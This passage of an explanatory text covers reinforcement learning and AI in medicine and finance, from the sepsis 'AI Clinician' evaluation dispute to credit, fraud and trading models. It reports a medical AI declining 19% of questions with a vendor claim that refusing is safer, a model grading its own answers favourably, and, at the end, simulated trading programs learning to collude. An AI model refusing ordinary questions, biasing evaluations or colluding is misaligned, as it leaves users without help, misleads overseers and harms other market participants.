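R_n is the outcome for patient n. The denominator, π_b, is the probability that doctors would choose the recorded action a_t for a patient in condition s_t, and π_e is the probability that the new policy would. A learned policy usually recommends one action in each condition, so π_e is 1 if the doctor did the same and 0 if not. A single disagreement in the record makes the weight zero.

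If doctors have a 1 in 5 chance of taking the recommended action at each of ten steps, the chance that a record matches at every step is (1/5)^10, or 1 in 9,765,625. The largest sepsis studies have tens of thousands of patients. If such a record did turn up, it would get a weight of 9,765,625, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether that patient lived. Short records match far more often, with a chance of 1 in 125 for three steps. The method therefore relies heavily on patients who left intensive care quickly or died early, and they may have little in common with those who stayed for days.

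Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes, at the price of some bias, but it cannot bring back the missing patients. The effective sample size gives a rough idea of how many are left:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Four patients with equal weights count as four, but with weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 they count as about one (10,000 / 9,412). In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs against blood clots after a stroke, 44,894 patients counted as 93.6 for one of the learned policies. That is 0.21% of the patients, below the 10% minimum in a common rule of thumb. The largest weight was close to 10^15.

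### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when, so patient records contain a wide range of choices to learn from. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a system that learned doses from these records. It has become the standard example of reinforcement learning in medicine for both supporters and critics.

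The researchers, most of them at Imperial College London, had to turn intensive care into something like a board game:

- States. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm then used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort every step into one of 750 states.
- Actions. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible treatments.
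- Reward. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100 and one who had died earned −100. There was no reward along the way.
- Simulator. From 13,666 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of a Boston hospital's records, the team counted how often each treatment led from one state to another. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system would choose among treatments doctors had actually used.

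The team scored the doctors' choices with temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon. They then used policy iteration to find a better policy. This method estimates the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to the action with the highest estimated value, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. They did all this 500 times with different groupings of the patients. They chose the policy whose 95% confidence range for estimated value had the highest lower end, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at other American hospitals.

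All these estimates came from weighted importance sampling. To avoid weights of zero, the team assumed that the policy would follow its recommendation 99% of the time and choose another treatment 1% of the time. This gives every patient's record some weight, but often very little. If the 24 other treatments share the 1% equally and the doctors' probabilities are held fixed, one disagreement between doctor and policy makes a record's weight 0.99 / (0.01 / 24) = 2,376 times smaller than a match would.

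On the second set of hospitals, the median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. Survival scored +100 and death −100, so a death rate m has a value of 100 × (1 − 2m), ignoring a small discount for later outcomes. The two estimates then correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%, and including the discount would lower both rates. An improvement that large should raise suspicion because, as Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote, attempts to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed for 10 to 15 years.

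The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The team's second piece of evidence was that patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate, and the rate rose as doses went further above or below the recommendation.

Imperial College London told the public in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system had analysed the records of 96,000 patients. That is roughly the total in both databases, but the policy was learned from fewer than 14,000 of these records, and the rest were used mainly for testing.

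### The dispute over the evidence

Some of the sharpest warnings came from Gottesman's study, which three of the AI Clinician's researchers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also worked on. It appeared a few months earlier and tested a very similar policy on the same Boston database, again with 750 states, 25 treatments and four-hour steps. Of 3,855 patients set aside for testing, an average of only 25 had records that matched the learned policy throughout. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the typical patient. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

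With so little data, the result depended on the choice of estimator. The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A weighted estimator that also used a model of the patients favoured the learned policy. Without the model, this advantage disappeared, and a policy of never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors looked best. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those who had needed neither, and most of them were going to recover anyway.

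Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument about matching doses by drawing the same graph for their learned policy, for random treatment and for no treatment. All three curves were U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the doctors' doses matched. For vasopressors, the curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels a policy can recommend are tiny compared with the largest doses doctors give. Almost any policy will therefore seem to agree with doctors about the patients who are doing well. This is strong evidence against using the graph to support the AI Clinician, although the team did not draw it for the AI Clinician itself.

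The policies were also unstable. When Gottesman's team grouped the patients into 100 states and repeated the training from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Some learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received intensive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment more highly.

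Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a similar sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 models, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did. They argued that the system could score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases, because the evaluation then gives those patients almost no weight. They describe this as part of the training, which is not quite right, since the system was trained by policy iteration, which does not use importance sampling. But the AI Clinician's developers did use importance sampling to choose one of the 500 policies, and the later test at other hospitals used the same method, so a bias in the method could have affected both the choice and the test.

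Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the no-drug result was misleading because it counted only the healthiest patients. They said their own policy did not have this problem because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. That answers the criticism that the AI Clinician simply avoids treatment. But their explanation also means that the method can rank an obviously bad policy above real doctors, so a high score is weak evidence for any policy that differs much from current practice.

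The reply added two checks. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' recorded choices matched the AI Clinician's recommendation. Most of its advice therefore had some precedent, but a treatment that doctors choose 5% of the time is still unusual, and a patient's record would match the AI's policy only if doctors had made such choices many times in a row. The researchers also simulated 2.5 million patient histories from their transition table and got a death rate of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. The simulation used the doctors' policy, so it shows that the table reproduces the results of existing treatment, but not that it can predict the results of a different one.

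Jeter's team rebuilt the system, and their version advised no treatment while a patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours. This example is weak evidence about the original system because the rebuild used a different model, one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues also objected that nobody can judge a policy by one patient.

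The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as normal blood pressure, because a system rewarded only after 90 days doesn't learn how a dose and blood pressure are related. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments in earlier trials had improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but sometimes worsened long-term survival. The reply is more convincing on this point, because blood pressure is a proxy, like health costs, and patients care about survival, even though it gives a program much less to learn from.

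The reply also called the AI Clinician a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device". Doubts about the method remain. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data. The results varied with the measure and the set-up, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones. Researchers still evaluate new sepsis models on past records, as in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which uses MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database.

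Other researchers have looked for tests that do not depend on a single estimate. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that a policy can copy the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients as if it were good care. Komorowski's team had anticipated this and removed such patients from their data. The 2026 study proposes deliberately changing a patient's readings and checking the policy's response against treatment guidelines. For example, a tester could lower the recorded blood pressure and see whether the policy still recommends the same vasopressor dose. Luo's team used similar tests on their cooling system.

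In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards in sepsis treatment that they most wanted to prevent. They compared how often the AI Clinician and doctors made each kind of hazardous decision in the Boston records. The AI Clinician made three kinds less often than doctors, with no significant difference in the fourth. Adding penalties to the reward reduced its hazardous decisions further. Checks like these can rule out known mistakes without estimating survival, but a policy that passes them may still be no better than a doctor.

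### When the patients or the hospital change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. The AI Clinician would face it in most hospitals. Its training data came from one Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012, and other hospitals keep their records differently. In the second database, the team had to leave out 331 of 459 intensive care units because their data had gaps, and found more than 10,000 different labels for prescriptions of a single vasopressor. The timing of the data also differs. The Boston records date laboratory results by when staff took the sample, so in training the system had some results before any doctor could have seen them, which would not happen at the bedside.

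The four-hour steps also fit poorly with vasopressors, which act almost at once. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single step. The record may then show a normal average pressure alongside a large dose, which could train the system to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* studied this kind of problem in a simulated trial, where policies trained on regular time steps adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times, as they do in a real ward. Standard evaluations didn't reveal the weakness because the test records had been divided into the same regular steps.

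A policy can also cause a shift itself. Once it starts choosing treatments, its patients may end up in conditions that doctors' choices seldom produced, so its training data will contain few similar cases. Tesauro suspected the same weakness in backgammon programs that imitated experts.

In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, including Komorowski, examined whether the AI Clinician could help earlier, in the emergency department, where doctors make some of the most important decisions about sepsis. As the title indicates, moving the model was not straightforward, and the central question was whether emergency departments collect enough data for it. A patient who arrived an hour ago has few test results and almost no treatment history, while the AI Clinician was trained on data from closely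 monitored intensive care patients.

Doctors would also have to decide what to do with the advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses for a selection of 24 patient cases. Seeing the AI Clinician's suggestion changed their prescriptions significantly, and adding a simple explanation made no further difference. The advice could therefore improve treatment or, if it was bad, do harm even with a doctor in charge. The experiment used cases on a computer, so it measured the effect on prescriptions but not on patient outcomes.

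In the original 2018 paper, Komorowski's team called for prospective trials, in which researchers follow new patients. Their bedside pilot has not yet shown an effect on survival. In May 2026, the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still concluded that models of this kind need prospective evaluation before doctors use them at the bedside.

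## Does each sector still need its own training data?

The AI Clinician started with no medical knowledge and learned its policy from one hospital's records. A developer today can start with a foundation model trained on much of the public internet, including a good part of the medical and financial literature. Depending on the task, such a model may still lack public facts, records private to one institution, or practical knowledge that nobody wrote down. Training larger models on more text has filled in most of the public facts. It cannot provide private records, and it adds practical knowledge only where that knowledge has left traces in text.

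### Four ways to add sector knowledge

The oldest way is to write rules by hand, which produces an expert system. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics. One of them concluded, with a certainty of 0.7, that round, Gram-positive bacteria growing in chains were streptococci. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their certainties:

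combined certainty = c₁ + c₂ × (1 − c₁)

In MYCIN, a second rule with a certainty of 0.4 would raise the certainty of the same conclusion from 0.7 to 0.82. In a blind test in 1979, specialists found MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford experts, but hospitals never used it routinely. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed XCON for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it daily to check that customers' orders contained all the right parts. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and engineers had to change about half of them every year as the products changed. Writing rules also requires experts to explain how they reach a judgement, which they often can't do.

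Labelled data avoids that problem, because the experts only have to give the right answer for each example. But a model trained this way usually does only one job. *Virtual medicine*, a review of medical AI, describes most current systems as specialised and hard to adapt to other uses.

Further training, often called fine-tuning, adjusts a foundation model's weights using sector text, sector questions and answers, or both. The model already handles language, so it needs fewer examples than one trained from scratch, although it may lose some general skill.

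Retrieval supplies a model with documents at the time of use, without changing its weights. A program splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model along with the question. When a guideline changes, someone replaces the document. If the documents are short enough, the program can skip the search and supply them whole.

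General models can read supplied records well. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment, and the best answered 95.3% correctly. These questions had answers in the records, which suits a model working from supplied text.

### Finance models against general models

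In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model trained on 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text and a similar amount of general text. It led on several financial language tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared published results on ConvFinQA, a test of arithmetic on company reports. GPT-4 had answered about 76% of the questions correctly, and BloombergGPT 43%.

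*InvestPhilBench* (2026) finds the same division in later work. Finance training helps a good deal with tasks such as judging whether news is positive or identifying company names, but it does not close the gap with leading general models on complex reasoning. In the paper's own pilot, the general models were also larger than the finance models, so their advantage may come from size.

The best recent evidence for finance training comes from models of moderate size. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that its models beat general Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three finance tests. *FEVO* (2025) reports that a finance model with 32 billion weights beat the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on most of its tests. Both are the developers' own results. *FEVO* also contains evidence that general reasoning training can improve results in finance. On an accountancy test, the general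 model Qwen2.5-32B scored 20.0, while a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason, without any special focus on finance, scored 50.4.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. It used the F1 score, which falls when a model misses errors or raises false alarms. Finance training raised one small model's score from 9.85% to 15.81%. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 52.33% on errors of general knowledge and 38.00% on the hardest kind of error, which requires calculation and knowledge of regulations. Starting from a stronger model would probably have helped more than finance training did.

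### Medical models against general models

*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a similar early result in medicine, in which Medprompt, a 2023 method, got a general model to match or beat medically tuned ones on standard tests without changing its weights. Medprompt showed the model solved examples similar to the question, had it reason step by step, and combined its answers across different orderings of the choices.

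The fairest way to measure what medical training adds is to compare a tuned model with the general model it was built from. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) made several such comparisons in *Medmarks*, scoring each model by its average win rate against the others across 19 tests. Medical training raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 0.461 to 0.502. Baichuan M3, a much larger Chinese medical model, scored 0.598, slightly below its general counterpart's 0.603, but did better than that model on open-ended questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general model, had the highest score, at 0.663.

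Other comparisons are less favourable to medical training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found relative gains of about 17% and 20% for two medical models over the models they were built from, but an untuned general model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, had the highest average score of all models tested. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models judge research when given whole scientific articles, and found a significant difference in only one pair of general and specialised models.

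*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out that medical and general models also differ in age, size and design, so a general model's win can't show that medical training failed. Warner and colleagues expect that tuning the best general models would improve them further. That is plausible, but their gains came from tuning weaker models, which had more room to improve.

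### Did the models already have the answers?

If a test question and its answer appear in the training text, a model can repeat the answer without working it out. Researchers call this contamination. General models are especially prone to it because their developers collect so much of the internet, but a specialised model built on a general one has the same problem. Its developers may also train it on practice questions from the same test. Eight of the 30 medical tests in *Medmarks* include a separate training set.

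Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, tried to avoid contamination by collecting new cases every week from online medical forums. They turned doctors' replies into lists of points that a good answer should contain. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases published after their training data ended. Yan and colleagues see this as a sign of contamination and outdated knowledge. But the scores fell by at most about four percentage points, and the newer cases may have been harder.

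Six models were tested on cases from January 2026 with and without retrieval. Retrieval raised the small Qwen3-14B's score from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2's only from 36.8% to 37.2%. This suggests that GPT-5.2 already had most of the public facts a search could find. GPT-5.2's lead over Baichuan M3 is less certain, because the grader was another OpenAI model whose scores correlated only moderately with physicians' scores (0.54).

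### The dispute over OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. It had a clear advantage in 2024, when a reviewer in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) complained that the general model Claude kept inventing the "perfect" study for each question. In June 2026 Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared it and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the results:

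| Test | General models | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 exam-style questions (MedQA) | 90.2–97.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| 500 HealthBench tasks, out of 100 | 77.0–88.0 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| 100 real questions from doctors, out of 4 | 3.52–3.62 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence called for a retraction, citing contamination and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures. Contamination could have inflated the general models' results on the two public tests. It is a poor explanation for their results on the third test, because the questions came from NYU's internal GPT system and the team has published only samples of them. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of those questions. Its owner, Wolters Kluwer, told reporters that refusing a vague or risky question may be safer,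 according to The Medical Republic's *Ouch*.

A second study reached the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The 620 questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the rivals were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. The main measure was

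win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

In a survey of physicians, OpenEvidence scored +24.7% for accuracy, compared with −1.5% for Claude, −2.1% for Gemini and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it.

In both studies, the winner was the kind of system that doctors had originally chosen to ask. The choice of grader also mattered. On HealthBench, Feng's physicians preferred OpenEvidence, while the three AI models that graded for Oermann's team had put it well behind. When Feng's team had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Neither study isolates the effect of training data, because each product combines a model with its own search system, sources and style of answer. Adam Rodman, a physician who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses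 OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

### Records that stay inside an institution

Oermann also co-wrote one of the strongest arguments for specialised training, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team trained the Lang1 family of models on 80 billion tokens of NYU's patient records and 627 billion from the internet. They tested the models on five predictions, including whether a patient would return within 30 days and whether an insurer would refuse a claim.

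The models were scored by AUROC, which for readmission is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who returned than to one who did not, so guessing scores 50%. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models scored only 36.6% to 71.7% on four of the five tasks. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with one billion weights beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%. The Lang1 model also worked at another health system.

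Retrieval helps less with predicting what will happen to a patient. A patient's record can show which drugs the patient takes, but not whether the patient will be back next month. A model has to learn that from what happened to many other patients, and hospitals do not publish those records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes models that Epic, a maker of hospital software, trained on pooled records to simulate a patient's future. Stanford HAI's *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky* likens such models to language models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were much less capable than ChatGPT.

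Banks have the same reason to use their own data. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model from the financial company Revolut that learned by filling in hidden parts of customers' histories. The model was trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users, according to *CADENCE* (2026), and Revolut then adapted it to credit scoring and fraud detection. This kind of training can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), a payment model first trained on transactions and then given a quarter of the fraud labels beat one trained from scratch on all of them.

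Larger models do not always help, even with data like this. *CADENCE* notes that *PRAGMA*'s modest gain in predicting repeat subscription payments barely changed as the model grew a hundredfold. Outsiders also have little to check, because Revolut published only relative improvements and *TREASURE* (2025), on Visa's payment model, withholds the detailed figures for detecting abnormal behaviour. Most published comparisons are with narrower payment models. They show that one model can serve several tasks, but not how far it would outperform a general language model fine-tuned on the same transactions.

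### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some knowledge is never written down. *FinBERT2* (2025) presents a small model for Chinese financial text. It used labels based on professional analysts' criteria, which it notes are often hard to express in a prompt, the written instruction to a model. The model scored 0.925 on sorting market comments into four classes, compared with 0.884 for general models of the same type. The analysts could label examples consistently enough to train a model, even if they would have struggled to write the rules for an expert system.

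Medical tests of AI models offer less direct evidence. When Yan's team had an AI model sort the leading models' worst answers by cause, missing or outdated knowledge accounted for at most 8%. Between 35% and 48% failed to fit the advice to the particular patient, for example by overlooking another illness. Doctors learn much of this skill through practice, but some of it appears in published cases, so general models may continue to improve at it. It is hard to tell how much they still lack, because a written test can only include what its writers could put into words.

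### Why robots are the clearest exception

Text and pictures accumulate on the internet whether or not anyone plans to train a model, but somebody usually has to run a robot to get useful records of physical action. Those records have to show what the robot's cameras and sensors registered, which commands its motors received and what happened next. At one attempt a minute, a single robot working around the clock would need almost two years to record a million attempts. Ando notes in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that even the largest public robot datasets are small compared with internet collections and lean towards tasks that people can record safely and repeatedly.

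The records are also tied to particular machines. Ando's example is the word "grasp", which means a different physical action for a suction cup, a two-fingered gripper and a robot hand. A command that closes two fingers doesn't work on a suction cup, and moving a camera changes how an object appears in the robot's images. By contrast, a description of bacterial infection is equally useful for training different language models.

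General robot models may eventually learn to handle these differences. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) suggests that a model might come to switch between robots much as language models switch between languages. Models trained on internet images and text already have useful knowledge of objects and instructions, and data from one robot can help to train another. But the paper assessed 324 robot models against 149 industrial criteria, including safety, speed and ease of integration, and even the best model met only a fraction of them. Data is only one of several reasons for that result, but a factory that buys a general robot model should still expect to collect examples with its own grippers, cameras and parts.

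## How does AI work and fail in finance?

Banks have far more usable records than robot makers do. Every loan and payment leaves a record, and the outcome is usually a sum of money, which is closer to a game's score than most hospital outcomes are. But lenders see outcomes only for the loans they made, fraudsters change their methods when a bank starts catching them, and a large trade moves the price it depends on.

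### Four uses and how common they are

| Use | Input | Output | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Income, debts and past repayments | Probability that the applicant will not repay | A loan officer, or a cut-off set by the lender |
| Fraud detection | A payment's amount, place and device, and the customer's recent habits | A risk score, within a fraction of a second | A rule that blocks the payment, or an analyst who reviews it |
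| Trade execution | A large order, the time left, current prices and volumes | A series of smaller orders | The program itself |
| Language-model agents | Written instructions, documents, sometimes access to accounts | Text, or an action such as a payment | An employee, a customer or the agent itself |

Credit scoring and fraud detection mostly use supervised learning. Reinforcement learning is used in trade execution. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025).

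The best-known adoption figures count firms that use any kind of AI, regardless of how much they use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of financial firms in Britain used AI in 2024, up from 58% two years earlier. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) still relied on that figure in July 2026, while regulators worked on a new survey. Pedro Machado, a supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), put the share of large supervised banks using AI at over 85%, according to a summary in iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on AI reports that most EU banks use it to look for fraud and money laundering and to score credit. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong rise in both uses between 2023 and 2024.

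*Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking executives in which 99% said their institutions used AI in decisions, but only 18% had working arrangements for governing it. 42% of the banks had no "kill switch" for shutting down a misbehaving model. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks, commissioned the survey, so the figures warrant some caution. However, the ECB also found gaps in its 2025 workshops with 13 banks, only about half of which had set up dedicated AI policies or committees, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*.

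### Credit scoring and the missing outcomes

A credit model learns from past loans, which went only to applicants the lender accepted. Suppose 1,000 people with short credit histories apply for a loan. Loan officers approve the 200 who have steady jobs, and 10 of them (5%) don't repay. Of the 800 they turn down, 160 (20%) would not have repaid, but the lender never learns this. If the records don't show who had a steady job, a model trained on the 200 loans will predict a 5% default rate for everyone with a short history. A lender that trusted the model and approved all 1,000 would expect 50 defaults and get 170.

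The job plays the same role here as a doctor's unrecorded reasons for choosing a drug. Testing the model on other past loans would not reveal the error, because the same officers approved those too. The opposite error, wrongly rejecting a group of reliable people, can last even longer, because the lender makes no loans to them and so collects no evidence that would correct it.

Lenders can get some of the missing information by approving a random sample of applicants they would normally reject. With 100 such loans, a 20% default rate, a loss of $2,000 on each default and a profit of $200 on each repaid loan, the experiment costs $24,000. A cheaper option is to check whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but this covers only people whom another lender accepted. Statistical methods known as reject inference fill in the missing outcomes by assumption. Which model looks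 best can then depend on the assumption, as with the rarely used treatments in the ICU-Sepsis test environment.

Lenders also learn outcomes late, because a loan may take years to fail. The training data from a period of low unemployment therefore include few borrowers who lost their jobs and stopped paying. A model trained on them may predict well until the next recession, then predict poorly when the lender most needs it.

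Some inputs cause harm even if they predict repayment well. In July 2025 the American student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, partly over its AI underwriting. Earnest had used the average default rate at an applicant's college as an input, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

### Fraud detection and false alarms

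Fraud is rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is a fraud, and that a system catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, 1,000 are frauds and the system catches 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts, or 8.7%, are frauds, which is fewer than one in eleven. The general formula is:

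share of alerts that are frauds = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate of fraud, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. To make half of the alerts correct, the bank would have to cut false alarms from 1% to about 0.095% without missing any more frauds.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because this system is right about 99.0% of payments, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%. A system can be worth using even if most of its alerts are false. If checking an alert costs $5 and each fraud caught saves $300, the bank spends $54,700 to save $285,000. But nearly 10,000 honest customers have had a payment questioned, and analysts who see ten false alarms for every fraud may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

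Fraudsters can also test the system with small payments, see which ones go through and change their approach, so the detector's success makes its training data out of date. The bank may be slow to notice because most alerts are false. If detection fell from 95% to 60% in the example, the number of alerts would drop only from 10,940 to 10,590. The bank would learn about the missed frauds later, when customers complained. According to Noto, only 19% of banks monitor in real time whether changing conditions are making their models less accurate.

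Criminals also use AI to commit fraud. The City of London Police's count of AI-linked frauds rose from 193 to 956 in 2025/26, according to AMLP Forum, a site for anti-money-laundering professionals. Part of the rise may come from better recording, and victims often can't tell whether a caller's voice or a document was generated by AI.

### Trade execution and prices that respond

A pension fund that offers a million shares at once will get a poor price, so an execution program sells them in pieces. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, use a standard model of the cost:

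price received = current price − a × shares sold

next price = current price − κ × shares sold + random change

The first effect, a, applies only to the sale itself, while the second, κ, lasts. With a = 0.002, κ = 0.001 and a starting price of 10, someone who sells 100 shares at once receives 9.80 for each and loses 20 compared with the starting price. Selling them in ten lots of 10 loses only 6.50, ignoring random price changes.

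Past prices don't show how the market would have reacted to a new program's orders, so a simulator that simply replays those prices makes fast selling look free. Developers therefore have to estimate the reaction, and the estimate is least certain for orders larger than any in the records.

### Knight Capital

Execution programs also act faster than people can follow. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. Its order-routing program used no machine learning. The regulator's order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains what went wrong.

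Knight was installing new code on eight servers to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 engineers had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. A technician then forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

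When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and $3.15 billion of unintended sales. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

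Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that received the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, which the positions would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that did not display the limits.

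Knight's engineers first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too. The firm had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It later paid $12 million in the first case under the SEC's market access rule, according to the SEC (2013) press release.

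Nobody could have approved those trades one by one. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped them, and so could a check that the orders leaving the router matched those entering it. Both safeguards would work equally well on orders from a learned policy, because neither depends on why the orders are wrong. The failed repair also shows that firms need a tested way to stop all trading before they know the cause of a fault.

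### Programs that learn to collude

Dou and colleagues studied a failure that position limits would not catch. They simulated a market in which two programs traded a new asset in every period and were given its value. Noise traders placed random orders, another group of investors responded only to the price, and a market maker set the price after seeing the combined orders of the programs and the noise traders.

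Each program used Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning. It kept a table with an estimated value, Q, for every order size in every situation. A situation consisted of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the program updated one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α was 0.01, and the discount factor ρ was 0.95, so later profits counted slightly less. The programs tried random orders at first and gradually settled on the ones with the highest Q. The programs could not communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own profit.

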